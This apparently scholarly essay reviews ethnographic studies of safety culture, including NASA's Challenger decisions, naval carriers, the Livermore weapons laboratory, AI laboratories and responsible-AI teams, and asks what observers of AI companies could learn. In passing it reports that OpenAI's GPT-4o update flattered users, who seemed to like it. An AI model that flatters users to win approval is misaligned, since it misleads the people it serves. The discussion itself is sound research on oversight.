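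Vaughan could reconstruct safety work at NASA because the archive was unusually good. NASA documented its decisions in great detail, and the Commission had the power to demand every paper about the boosters. It left more than 122,000 pages in the National Archives, along with some 9,000 pages of interviews with witnesses. The Commission had three months and searched by keyword, while Vaughan spent most of a decade reading the decisions in order and comparing what people said after the accident with what they had signed at the time. She also interviewed the main participants. Few researchers studying a company will get such an archive unless an official investigation forces the company to release its records.

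Vaughan found in the documents that information lost detail as it moved up through NASA's reviews. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top-level review, the material had been cut to two pages and a ten-minute presentation, and the contradictory data was gone. The scientists Latour and Woolgar studied dropped caveats from their claims in much the same way. NASA's outside safety regulators could not make up for this loss. They visited only occasionally, unlike the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and they heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers already considered it serious.

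Vaughan reconstructed the teleconference by combining the accounts of all 34 participants. They first learned what had happened at the other sites when she sent them her draft. An ethnographer sitting with NASA's staff in Florida would have heard nothing on the line during the half hour in which Thiokol, in Utah, changed its position.

But nobody took field notes in Utah either. People recounted that half hour after seven deaths, when they had strong reasons both to remember it accurately and to put it in a favorable light. Vaughan acknowledges that she couldn't observe NASA's culture before the accident, and that a historian has to ask what went unrecorded. Years later she noticed that the archive contained almost nothing from women. She had rejected the idea that a macho culture drove the launches, partly because NASA delayed them so often, but she had not looked for women at NASA who might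 have told her otherwise.

Some of the documents also fit Vaughan's account poorly. She argues that Boisjoly and the other engineers accepted the risk until the teleconference, and that when he warned of a "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo, he was using a routine label that NASA applied to more than 700 parts. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions. But in the same memo he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which doesn't sound like routine labelling. His colleague Robert Ebeling began a report that October with the word "HELP!" and thought that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, though he admitted that he hadn't told the right people. The Commission also found that NASA required staff to report launch constraints to a higher level and that this one never reached that level, which is hard to reconcile with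 Vaughan's conclusion that nobody broke the rules.

Normalization probably explains the launches up to early 1985 better than it explains the last few months, when several engineers had stopped accepting the damage but could not get their concerns heard. Boisjoly told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets," but no other participant objected to the draft.

### Perrow, Sagan and the choice of sites

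The Berkeley group drew more criticism for its method than Vaughan did. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are so complex, and their parts so tightly coupled, that serious accidents are bound to happen. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." The carriers looked like a counterexample. In a 1993 book on nuclear weapons safety, the political scientist Scott Sagan contrasted Perrow's view with the Berkeley group's as a pessimistic and an optimistic theory.

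The group chose its sites because they were already safe, so it could not know whether carriers with bad records also had a dozen people listening in on every landing. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project*, answers that the choice was deliberate and that the group never intended to take a large sample. This is a fair defence of the work as description, but Rochlin and colleagues also said that they had identified causal factors, and for that they needed a comparison. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers choose cases by the outcome they want to explain.

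Flight Safety Australia reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but over those decades it also adopted angled decks and better landing equipment, so the crews' habits can explain only part of the improvement. The group could make one small comparison, using the carrier with the shortened training. Bourrier made a larger one at four nuclear power plants, where she found that workers improvised around procedures often at some plants but rarely at others, depending on how the plant was organised.

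The need for access makes the selection problem worse, because researchers can observe only organisations that let them in, and those with something to hide have less reason to do so. Perrow also suspected the researchers of "going native". Their 1987 article gives him some support. They published it in a Navy journal, thanked the Navy as their "gracious host" and argued that safety depended on enough funding for time at sea, which the Navy could have used in a budget dispute. But they also reported the risks of the shortened training and wrote that the Navy was reluctant to admit it wasn't ready "until the situation is far into the red zone", which researchers who had gone native would probably have left out.

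La Porte denied that the theories competed and described his group's work as a continuation of Perrow's, but Perrow disagreed. Bourrier points out that Perrow and Sagan relied on documents written after the event, so they did not observe ordinary work directly. She credits the quarrel with encouraging researchers to study normal operations, as airlines also do when they put observers in cockpits. Rochlin came to regret the name "high reliability organization" because it implied that his group had graded its sites against a fixed standard. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

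### Which signs carry over to AI

The Berkeley group and Vaughan both discussed how far their findings apply to other organizations, though neither was writing about AI companies. Vaughan thinks the normalization of deviance is very general. She sees it in relationships that break down and in agencies that overlook abuse by foster families, and she believes the same causes led NASA to lose a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. If she is right, an observer at an AI lab could look for the signs she found in NASA's files: limits that rise after each result that exceeds them, exceptions that staff renew for every release, caveats that disappear between working-level and top-level meetings, and objectors who have to prove there is a danger.

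These signs don't prove that something is wrong. Vaughan chose her case by its outcome, so she can't say how often organisations behave this way without coming to harm. Engineers who revise a limit after a good test may be right to do so. To judge whether they are, an observer would need to know what the original limit was for and whether the new evidence bears on it.

The carrier findings are harder to transfer to AI companies. Rochlin's 1993 criteria, which Roberts repeats, say that the organisations his group had in mind cannot easily trade safety for output. They also avoid learning their main task by trial and error, for fear that they would not get another try after the first error. OpenAI's launch and rollback of the GPT-4o update was that kind of trial and error. An AI company could still adopt the rule that anyone on deck can stop a launch. An observer could find out whether anyone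 had used the rule and what happened to them afterwards.

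## Gusterson at a nuclear weapons laboratory he could not enter

In 1987 Hugh Gusterson, an English anthropologist, moved to Livermore, California, to study the people who designed nuclear weapons at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had 8,000 employees. National security law forbade him to observe them at work. *How to Study People Who Do Not Want to be Studied* (Souleles, 2018) quotes his complaint about this restriction. He had neither the kind of access the US Navy gave the Berkeley researchers on its ships nor an archive like the one a presidential commission left Vaughan. His book, *Nuclear Rites* (1996), is a good test of how much an ethnographer can learn about a workplace she never sees.

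### Life around the laboratory

Gusterson came to the subject as an opponent of nuclear weapons. He had worked in San Francisco for the nuclear freeze movement, which sent him to a high school to debate Tom Ramos, a weapons designer from the Livermore laboratory. In *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, he told Dreifus (2002) that he was shocked to find he liked Ramos and began to wonder what kind of people did this work. Stanford had admitted him to study Africa, but the laboratory was only an hour's drive away.

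Gusterson had no security clearance, so he could visit only the site's cafeteria. In a public talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he recalls that he started with a single contact, the son of a weapons designer. The father, who had escaped from North Korea as a young man, talked about his life for three hours and then offered the names of five colleagues. Those colleagues referred Gusterson to others, and soon dozens of scientists were willing to talk.

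Between interviews he did what he calls "deep hanging out". Over two years he shared three houses with people who worked at the laboratory. He went to church most Sundays, got to know the ministers, ran up a bar tab, and joined the singles' group and two teams in the laboratory's sports league. He always told people what he was doing. At a presentation he gave on his research, one H-bomb designer came in a loincloth and shook a goat's head with a rattle in it every time he made a point. Gusterson also studied the antinuclear activists who protested at the gates, and wrote a chapter of the book about them.

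In a review of *Nuclear Rites*, Yee (1998) says that secrecy left Gusterson with interviews instead of participant observation. That is true of the laboratory but less true of the town, where he took part in the scientists' lives almost everywhere except at work.

### Nader's call and Gusterson's revision

Anthropologists have mostly studied people with less power than themselves. In 1972 Laura Nader, an American anthropologist, urged her colleagues to "study up" as well, meaning to study the powerful institutions of their own society. She expected problems of access and method. Gusterson returned to these problems in *Studying Up Revisited* (1997). He argued that researchers who study up may have "to abandon, or at least subordinate" participant observation, and he proposed what he called polymorphous engagement, in which the researcher meets people at many scattered sites, sometimes only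 online, and gathers what she can from interviews, social events, newspapers and official documents.

Rubinstein (1998), in *Methodological Challenges in the Ethnographic Study of Multilateral Peacekeeping*, agreed that such strategies are often necessary, but pointed out that a researcher who uses them still has to get in and win people's trust. He had studied United Nations military observers in Egypt, whose chief barred him from riding with them to their desert posts, for diplomatic and security reasons. So for six weeks he sat in the bar of their Cairo headquarters, the building's only public room, for four or five hours a day, four days a week. He couldn't buy anyone a coffee, because the bar took only vouchers that he was not entitled to buy. People got used to him anyway, and in practice the travel ban largely lapsed. His experience suggests that a researcher shouldn't give up on participant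 observation too early when only an official's discretion keeps her out, but Gusterson was kept out by law.

Souleles wanted to study private equity firms, which buy companies to manage and resell them. He contacted 100 firms and got into none. He had more success at industry conferences, where he met investors and the many professionals who work with them. Sherry Ortner, an anthropologist who used the same approach in Hollywood, calls it "interface ethnography", meaning research at events where a closed group presents itself to the public. Souleles argues that these events offer a broader cross-section than referrals do. Referrals were a weakness of Gusterson's interviews, because a scientist asked for names will probably think first of colleagues he gets on with. The churches and sports teams gave Gusterson some contacts that didn't depend on referrals.

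### How the work came to seem ethical

Many of the scientists were liberals, though Gusterson had expected to find conservative Republicans. Some had protested against the Vietnam War, and about three-quarters of those he interviewed were active Christians. Few had joined out of hostility to communism, although the designer from North Korea had. They talked about the equipment, the teamwork and the relaxed atmosphere. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* (1996) adds that many didn't want a university career of grant proposals and tenure battles.

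One former Vietnam protester had left graduate school when physics jobs were scarce. He reasoned that any conventional weapons he designed would kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by deterring a war. Another scientist told Gusterson that working on conventional weapons would be immoral. The deterrence argument depends on nobody ever using nuclear weapons, and the scientists said they were sure nobody would.

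Gusterson believed that the laboratory shaped how its scientists thought, as well as hiring people who already thought this way. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, he writes that it "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements". Part of this was vocabulary. He told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that the scientists always called the bomb they tested a "device", and that they spoke of people as "carbonized" rather than incinerated. But life histories are weak evidence that the laboratory changed anyone's beliefs, because a scientist ten years into the job will probably explain why he joined in terms he has learned since.

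Gusterson asked every scientist he interviewed whether they had thought about the ethics of their work. They repeatedly told him that he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about it and their colleagues didn't. He concluded that many of them thought about ethics, but that the laboratory gave them no place to discuss it together. Someone who interviewed only one or two of them might have believed what they said about their colleagues.

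This also helps explain what critics reported. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, believed that most employees had never thought much about the morality of their work. Debra Rosenthal, who wrote a book about Los Alamos and Sandia, two weapons laboratories in New Mexico, said that ethics never came up in conversation. If people kept their doubts to themselves, they would have looked thoughtless to each other and to visitors. Becker's medical students similarly hid their idealism from their friends.

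Becker would have objected, though, that Gusterson raised the subject himself. Few people will admit to an anthropologist that they have never considered the ethics of designing hydrogen bombs. The remark about colleagues is better evidence, because Gusterson hadn't asked about them.

### Secrecy as a daily practice

Regular staff at the weapons laboratories needed a Q clearance, which gave them access to secret nuclear information. Gusterson treats the clearance investigation of new scientists as a rite of passage. He found that staff interpreted the secrecy rules differently and that the laboratory applied them unevenly. But in an extract in LASG's *Working with Secrets*, he argues that secrecy set the scientists apart as an elite, made them loyal to the group, and subjected them to a vague surveillance that some began to carry out on themselves.

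Rosenthal's book on the New Mexico laboratories gives more detail about secrecy in daily office work. Infractions included leaving a safe's dial on the last number of the combination and keeping a radio with a built-in tape recorder in the office. At Sandia, people lost their jobs after three infractions. One man there carried his papers under his arm when he went to the bathroom. More worryingly, a young designer at Los Alamos told Rosenthal that his group had no peer review, so "people can do very bad technical work here and nobody knows." He was disgruntled and hoped to leave, and one complaint doesn't establish that the work was bad. But if he was right about the lack of review, neither his colleagues nor outsiders had a good way to find out whether it was.

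Gusterson was well placed to see how secrecy affected scientists' lives outside work. Scientists could not explain a bad week to their families, and wives called themselves "science widows". People who left weapons work might not be able to show a new employer what they had done. "They've really mortgaged their careers to American national defense," he told MIT News. Being unable to show past work probably made it harder to resign over a disagreement, though Gusterson could not observe how often anyone wanted to.

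### Nuclear tests and confidence

Until 1992, designers competed to get their ideas past review committees and onto the schedule of tests in Nevada. The winners often spent months preparing, working 70 or 80 hours a week near the end, and some slept on cots in their offices. Workers lowered the device into a deep hole with instruments that had to measure the explosion before it destroyed them, and then filled the hole in. By the 1980s the designers in the control room saw only needles flickering on their screens. A few hours after the explosion, the ground usually collapsed into a crater. Gusterson had to put this account together from what scientists told him.

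Designers learned from a test whether they had understood the physics. Gusterson argues that tests were also a ritual through which young scientists became full members of the group, since apprentices trained until they got a test of their own. He suggests that tests also had an effect "at a deep unconscious level", where a scientist who correctly predicted an explosion could feel that he controlled the weapon.

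The claim about apprenticeship is easier to support, because scientists could describe how they had trained, while interviews cannot confirm an unconscious belief. Scientists also had simpler reasons to want tests. A teaching page from McMaster University quotes one who wanted to test weapons already built "just to make sure that nothing has happened" to them, because things change. Still, Gusterson noticed a gap in the reasoning, since a device that explodes with the predicted force is good evidence about its design but not evidence that governments will never use it.

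When the United States stopped testing in 1992, one scientist put a sign on his door that read "Will work for food". Older scientists insisted nothing could replace a live test, while younger ones thought simulation could replace some aspects of one. The government paid for powerful lasers and supercomputers to simulate parts of an explosion. Even with these, senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos have said that the reliability of the weapons ultimately depends on expert judgment, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* Besides losing data, the laboratories therefore had to find another way to train experts and decide whose judgment to trust.

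### What an observer can learn from outside

Gusterson could learn from outside the laboratory how scientists justified their work to him, what assumptions they shared and how the job affected their families. He could not sit in a design review and see whether a junior physicist questioned a calculation, or what happened to her if she did. Even his finding that the laboratory had no space for discussing ethics is an inference from what people told him in private, and it could be wrong about a group whose members discussed it over lunch.

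The people who agree to talk may also describe the work as they would like it to be. Seaver's *Algorithms as culture* offers tactics for studying software systems without full access to the companies that make them. He builds on polymorphous engagement but calls his version "scavenging". In a passage quoted by inkdroid (2018), he reports that some interviewees repeated the company's official position, while others disclosed inside information, often only after several interviews. People from different companies also talked to each other in conference hallways, despite their secrecy obligations.

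An interviewer should therefore go back to the same people and ask about events as well as opinions. Asking "How does the group handle objections?" tends to get the official answer. If she asks when someone last objected and what the meeting did next, she can check the account with another person who was there, preferably one she met independently. Former employees and spouses have different reasons to slant a story, so they are useful even when they know less. She should record "the group reviews every design" as one man's claim until one of them confirms it.

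Gusterson ended the book with fourteen pages of comments by nine of the people in it, including laboratory workers, church leaders and activists. This unusual check lets readers see where the subjects disagreed with him. But if all the scientists shared a mistaken belief about their workplace, their comments would not correct it.

A researcher with a clearance could have checked more of this directly. *The Social Life of Los Alamos* (2004) draws on more than twelve years of participant observation and interviews by someone who grew up in the town and spent several years as a Q-cleared employee in security and intelligence. That access also brings a legal duty to keep classified information secret, so a cleared researcher may learn things she can't publish. Gusterson had no such duty, and no contract let the laboratory edit his findings. Anthropic, by contrast, could redact the report of outside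 evaluators who worked there in 2026.

The scientists influenced Gusterson even though he was independent of the laboratory. He had bad dreams about nuclear war when he arrived, but they stopped as he came to share the scientists' ease with the bomb. He told Dreifus that anthropologists who aren't changed by the culture they study haven't done their fieldwork properly. MIT News reported that he now saw weapons work as "important and honorable", but in the passage it quotes from his book, those words describe what the scientist in the debate believed. Gusterson remained a critic. When a warhead designer denied that the United States had any treaty commitment to end the arms race, Gusterson mailed him a photocopy of the treaty.

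Gusterson later criticized his own work in Russia, where he interviewed a handful of weapons scientists in the 1990s. In the abstract of UBC Anthropology's *I was wrong when I studied Russian nuclear weapons scientists*, he says he saw them as variants of the American designers rather than as Russians. He also says he failed to think through the risk the interviews posed to them, because anthropologists tend to worry about protecting the powerless, not elites.

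### Secrecy at AI companies

Gusterson's methods carry over to AI companies better than his findings do. AI companies protect their secrets with confidentiality agreements rather than national security law, so they can let an observer in if they choose. A researcher who is turned away can still interview staff repeatedly, go to conferences and talk to former employees, as later studies of AI safety researchers have done. She could also ask Gusterson's question about ethics and see whether employees describe their colleagues as less worried than themselves. If they do, she would have reason to ask where staff can discuss their doubts, though the answer may differ from the one at Livermore.

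The limits would also be much the same. A tester who shared a house with her would have good reasons not to mention a worrying result over dinner. Even if he did, she would not hear what the people deciding on the launch said about it.

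## Three studies from inside AI laboratories

Unlike Gusterson, who had to ask weapons designers what happened at work, Diana Forsythe, Florian Jaton and Yung-Hsuan Wu could sit beside the people they studied, in AI laboratories with far fewer secrets to protect. Forsythe, an American anthropologist, observed people building expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s. Jaton, a researcher in science and technology studies, spent more than two years in a Swiss image-processing laboratory. Wu, a master's student, spent three months with a small team in Belgrade that was automating conference reports.

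The three studies examined how builders decide what a system should do and when it is good enough. None was designed to study safety, but an AI company makes these decisions too whenever it designs a safety test.

### Forsythe among the knowledge engineers

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from a human specialist. One rule in MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, used a bacterium's stain, shape and ability to grow without oxygen to suggest its species. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy's essay for an MIT course on the history of computing, describes how "knowledge engineers", usually graduate students, sat face to face with an expert and slowly turned complicated reasoning into such rules. Many of the programs performed very well technically, but their intended users resisted them.

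Forsythe spent a year, from 1987 to 1988, as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory and later worked at the University of Pittsburgh. She observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories. Both her parents were computer scientists, and one chapter of her posthumous collection, *Studying Those Who Study Us*, is about doing research in their field.

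The Stanford project was also meant to be useful to the people Forsythe was studying. In *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, Forsythe and Buchanan (1989) explained why anthropology was relevant to building these programs and listed pitfalls in how the engineers interviewed experts and thought about the task. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at the laboratory and one of her hosts, helped write up the early results.

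The engineers thought the nature of knowledge was fairly obvious. In Roy's summary of Forsythe's findings, they treated it as something that experts have in their heads, that novices lack, and that applies everywhere. They assumed that people reason with formal rules, much as their programs did. Social scientists would also count as knowledge what people know but can't easily put into words, and what members of an organisation know collectively, such as whom to ring when a test result looks odd. The engineers relied on interviews, which bring out only what people are aware of knowing, and did not watch experts at work to check what they had said. Most systems drew on a single expert, whom the engineers took to represent the whole field.

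Forsythe's *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) describes how the engineers were just as selective about their own jobs. They counted solving problems and writing code as work, but tended not to count meetings, teaching, email and looking after the computers, although these filled much of the day. Forsythe called these omissions deletions, and she thought they mattered because the engineers studied experts in the same way. A doctor describing how she diagnoses an infection may well leave out the phone call to the laboratory, and an engineer who doesn't think of phone calls as work won't ask about it.

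Forsythe connected this habit with a fault that the engineers knew well. Expert systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff". They did well on the cases their rules covered and failed badly just outside them. As a hypothetical example, a program with excellent rules for infections might recommend a pregnancy test for a man because nobody had thought to write down that men don't get pregnant. Forsythe argued that the engineers' unspoken assumptions about what was worth recording had helped cause this problem, which they saw as purely technical.

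She was probably right about part of the cause. But she would have needed to compare systems built from interviews with systems built from watching experts at work to know how much of the problem observation would have solved. Roy instead thinks the engineers came to see knowledge as rules because they had to express everything as formal rules. He points out that other AI researchers were already writing in 1993 that any way of representing knowledge leaves something out. An observer could have tested his explanation by spending time in an AI laboratory that didn't use rules.

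Today's language models learn from huge amounts of text, so their developers don't need a specialist to dictate rules. Yet much research on eliciting expert knowledge still treats that knowledge as a discrete thing that can be extracted from a person, according to *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning researchers use the term "expert".

The same view could distort a safety test. Suppose a company asks a virologist to write questions that measure whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. She will find it much easier to write questions about published protocols than about sensing that a cell culture is going wrong. A model could then score highly without being much help in the lab, or be good at practical troubleshooting that no question covers. Someone who sat with her while she wrote the questions could record what she left out and why.

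### Jaton and the hand-marked photographs

Jaton's *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021) draws on fieldwork from late 2013 to early 2016 in a Swiss university laboratory for digital image processing. Jaton followed the laboratory's projects and learned to program so that he could take part. *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (Wu, 2024) explains his approach, which he adapted from the laboratory studies of the 1970s. He recorded "courses of action", the sequences of talk, gestures, looks and movements that end in a result such as a piece of code. Published papers leave most of this out and give a tidied account of the method.

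One team in the laboratory was working on saliency detection, which means picking out the parts of a photograph that catch a person's attention. Researchers judge a saliency algorithm against a "ground truth", a collection of images in which people have marked the right answers. The team thought the existing collections were too simple because their photographs tended to show one obvious object. So they gathered more complicated photographs, paid online workers to mark what stood out, and turned the marks into their own ground truth. They designed their algorithm to reproduce those answers and used the same ground truth to measure how well it did.

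An algorithm's score depends heavily on which pixels are marked in the reference set. Two common scores are precision, the share of the pixels the algorithm selects that are marked, and recall, the share of the marked pixels that the algorithm selects. In an invented photograph, a child and a dog each fill 1,000 pixels. Algorithm A selects only the child, and algorithm B selects both.

| What the reference set marks | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
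|---|---|---|
| The child only | precision 100%, recall 100% | precision 50%, recall 100% |
| The child and the dog | precision 100%, recall 50% | precision 100%, recall 100% |

Algorithm A is better by the first reference and algorithm B is better by the second, though neither program has changed.

Jaton argued that before an algorithm can solve a problem, somebody has to make that problem by deciding what goes in and what should come out. People usually think of the problem as already existing. He put the argument into the title of a 2017 article, *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*.

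That title is a little too strong. Two algorithms can do equally well on one reference set and behave quite differently on other photographs, and researchers elsewhere can test a published algorithm on their own images. But by the time the team had settled the marks, they had also decided what would count as a good result in their own tests, through many small judgements about which photographs to include, what to ask the workers and what to do when the workers disagreed.

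Safety tests involve similar judgements. To measure whether a model refuses dangerous chemistry requests, a company needs people to label which requests are dangerous and which answers count as help. If only a complete recipe counts, a model that supplies most of the steps will pass, but counting any mention of the chemicals would fail a model for repeating a school textbook. Either choice is a judgement about risk, but people at the release meeting see only a percentage. An observer who wants to see the judgement being made has to be there weeks earlier, when the labellers are arguing about borderline cases.

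### Wu and the conference reports

From October to December 2023, Wu observed the AI team of a Swiss-Maltese non-governmental organisation that he calls the Foundation. It supports diplomats from small and developing states and reports on international conferences about digital policy. The AI team shared the Belgrade office with four other teams. Wu made two trips there and otherwise joined meetings online. He recorded meetings and interviews with consent, looked at code and internal software, and took notes that separated events from his reflections on them. He was a paid intern at the Foundation, though he did the research for his thesis and describes it as academically independent.

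The team was building a system that transcribed and summarised recordings of conference sessions. Some versions included a chatbot that answered questions about what the speakers had said. Wu presents his findings as three vignettes.

He begins with the Foundation's executive director, who in 1992 had written a master's thesis about a rule-based system for assigning legal responsibility after international environmental accidents. The director later argued in a book chapter that software could carry information through a diplomat's whole workflow and automate the routine parts. In 2020 he saw a chance to build something like this for the Foundation's conference reports, which its staff had been writing by hand. He told the team to create a linked system, not a separate transcription or summarising tool, so each component had to produce output the next could use.

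To automate reporting, the team had to describe it as a series of general steps. The steps left out other things a human reporter might do, such as looking something up online, emailing a panellist to clarify a remark, or asking a colleague who knew the subject. Like the builders Forsythe had studied thirty years earlier, the team kept the parts of the job that were easy to describe.

Wu concludes that conceiving an AI model is a personal endeavour. The director's interests influenced this system, but a different director who wanted quick conference summaries might have built much the same one, because transcribing a recording and then summarising the transcript is the obvious way to produce them.

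The second vignette is about who decided what a good summary was. The team's manager thought of a session as a set of conversations, so he brought in a linguist. The linguist divided conversations into questions and answers and taught the team to recognise different types of question. A debater then explained answers as key points with supporting facts, and the team told the system to extract those points and facts from each speaker.

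The Foundation's lead reporter, however, wanted to know what was new at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting. She had covered it for years, and its main messages hardly changed. The team made comparison with earlier years part of its continuing research. Wu also influenced the standard. He drew flowcharts of a typical panel discussion, based on the handful of conferences he had attended, and wrote a script for a model to extract information by following them.

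These definitions would produce different reports. If a country brought the same well-supported complaint to the forum every year, it would appear in every summary under the debater's definition but drop out under the reporter's. Someone who read the finished instructions would find the words "key points" but might never learn that they came from a debater, or that a colleague had wanted something different.

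Wu's last vignette is about a fault in the chatbot. The chatbot's software had split the transcripts into chunks, such as paragraphs, and converted each chunk into a set of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings were close together. When a user asked a question, the software found the closest chunks and gave them to a language model, which wrote the answer.

The manager kept bringing up the example of a chunk of text in which Donald Trump says there should be a wall on the southern border of the United States. This is probably the official US position if Trump was president when he said it, and otherwise only his own. The chunk may not show whether he was president at the time, so the chatbot, which was built for diplomats, could present his personal opinion as US policy. In December 2023 the team began trying other ways of retrieving and transforming the text.

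The manager and his colleagues talked about this as a matter of system performance, and he never called it an ethical problem. Wu points out that it was one anyway, and credits the team with a button that showed users the passages each answer drew on. The button would let users catch an invented statement, but it would help less with the manager's own example, because the displayed passage would lack the same context.

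Wu then argues that every design decision is both technical and ethical. A single fault isn't enough to establish that. Describing this fault as a performance problem seems to have done no harm, since a wrong answer was bad for both performance and the user. But performance and users' interests conflicted in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, when users in the trial seemed to like a model that flattered them. An observer could list the faults that a team discusses as performance problems, then ask which ones the team would still fix if doing so lowered the scores.

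### Coding as a way in

Wu thinks the team let him in partly because he could code a little, which made him useful. He noticed what he calls a "skill-to-access" ratio. Someone who programs better can take on harder tasks, so the team trusts her more and shows her more technical material. This fits the other cases fairly well, since Latour worked as a technician at the Salk Institute and Jaton learned to program.

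It is still a hunch based on one site and one intern. Wu's access may also have depended on his contract, on the staff getting to know him, or on a director who liked the project, and he could not separate their effects from that of his coding. At a company with valuable model weights, more coding skill might at some point even reduce access, because a security team has more reason to worry about an outsider who could copy the weights.

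Taking part in the work also complicated the study. Wu helped define a good summary and then wrote about how the team defined one. He is open about this, and the stakes were low. An observer who had written part of a safety test would find it harder to report that the test was poor, and her colleagues would probably feel let down if she did.

Being able to code does not make someone an ethnographer. In an essay on ethnography as "invisible work", Forsythe disputed the idea that ethnography is just common sense. Her complaint applies to an AI company that asks an engineer to take notes on his own team. He would have excellent access, but he might leave phone calls out of his notes.

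Access also affected what Wu could publish. He couldn't reproduce most of the technical material because it belonged to research the Foundation was keeping internal. He withheld people's names, but his article cites the executive director's book chapter, so anyone who checks the references can identify the director. Participants had given written consent, and the director would have been hard to anonymise anyway, since an organisation has only one. A junior employee who had criticised the director would have been nearly as easy to identify in such a small team.

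### Small laboratories and frontier companies

Forsythe, Jaton and Wu each found people making judgements about what mattered and then building them into something that looked technical, whether a rule, a reference image or an instruction to a model. Their agreement is encouraging, but the findings are not fully independent. Wu took his method from Jaton, who also commented on drafts of Wu's article. All three were also looking for such judgements. The argument would be stronger with what Becker called negative cases, such as a design choice that the available hardware forced on a team whatever its members valued.

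*Thinking science with thinking machines* (Hoffman, 2015) describes how members of two academic AI laboratories managed the tension between understanding intelligence and building useful technology. Engdahl's *Pixels and Weights* uses fieldwork and interviews in computer vision laboratories to study the everyday work of teaching computers to see.

Nabben's *AI as a constituted system* (2024) deals more directly with questions of control. She studied BlockScience, an engineering firm for which she also did contract work, as it connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to its internal archive. She worked entirely online, using recorded calls, interviews and threads on Slack, the firm's chat service, so she could see conversations that someone in an office would have missed.

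BlockScience kept sensitive data out of the system, required people to review its output before sharing it, and gave a technical team the power to switch it off. Nabben concludes that an organisation with clear boundaries and lines of responsibility can hold a language model accountable. A reader may want to discount this slightly, because the firm was paying her for other work. The case was also an easy one, because BlockScience was using the output only for internal testing.

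Forsythe, Jaton, Wu and Nabben did not observe a frontier AI company. Nabben observed one of OpenAI's customers, and Wu's team also used OpenAI's tools. OpenAI had already decided how to train its models, what they should refuse and whether they were safe to release, and neither Nabben nor Wu could see how it made those decisions.

The stakes were also much lower. The worst outcome the Belgrade team discussed was a chatbot that misstated a country's position. Nobody there had to decide whether to withhold a model that might help people break into computer networks, with a launch date approaching and a rival about to release its own. Wu proposes that ethnographers keep running records inside AI laboratories for auditors to use, but he acknowledges nobody has tested the idea and that companies may not welcome them.

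These studies are therefore a better guide to where an observer should look than to what she would find. The Belgrade manager could repeat his example about the wall as often as he liked, because it took up only some of his employer's research time. A manager at a frontier company whose example would delay a launch might mention it once, or save it for a private conversation.

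## Responsible AI teams in technology companies

Large technology companies employ "responsible AI" or "AI ethics" staff to point out problem cases before a product ships. These staff mostly look for ordinary product harms, such as a face recognition system that makes more mistakes on people with darker skin, rather than catastrophes. According to Deng and colleagues, most of these companies began to take an active interest in responsible AI around 2018.

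### The first volunteers

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Fourteen worked on responsible AI individually rather than in a team, and eleven did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. The practitioners said their organisations mostly acted under pressure from the press or regulators, so some asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about a problem. In several cases a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in a model that was about to go live.

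All of this comes from interviews, and the researchers recorded only eleven of them. They could observe only a workshop at a machine learning conference, where small groups discussed an imaginary AI organisation. One recommendation was that people at several levels should be able to veto a product. This is evidence of what people who choose to attend such a workshop want, but not of how companies behave.

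### Decoupling

By 2022 many large companies had ethics teams, published principles and software for measuring fairness. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) examined what became of these commitments inside the companies. They interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI.

Ali and colleagues' main concept is decoupling, in which an organisation's formal policies separate from its daily practice or from the results the policies are meant to produce. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977. A school principal can announce a new teaching policy to satisfy parents, but she isn't in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Staff can also follow a policy without getting closer to its goal, for example by completing every fairness form but still shipping an unfair product. Ali and colleagues thought AI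 ethics was especially prone to decoupling because its results are hard to measure.

Interviewees described three obstacles, starting with launch schedules. Product managers controlled the time and money, and their companies rewarded frequent launches. Sam (all names are pseudonyms) said that nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams told her they had to get to launch. Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when a major change would mean missing the launch date. Ethics workers had better experiences when a team consulted them at the design stage.

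Companies also steered teams by "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and expected ethics workers to argue in the same terms. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to look for proof that harm on the platform would cost more than slowing users down. He never saw anyone find evidence that concrete. The night before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers similarly had to prove that the booster would fail. At technology companies, engineers who agreed to use a fairness tool asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them.

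The last obstacle was frequent reorganisation. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. Because ethics workers had little formal authority, they relied on knowing which manager would listen and which engineer had influence. Each reorganisation could undo months spent learning this.

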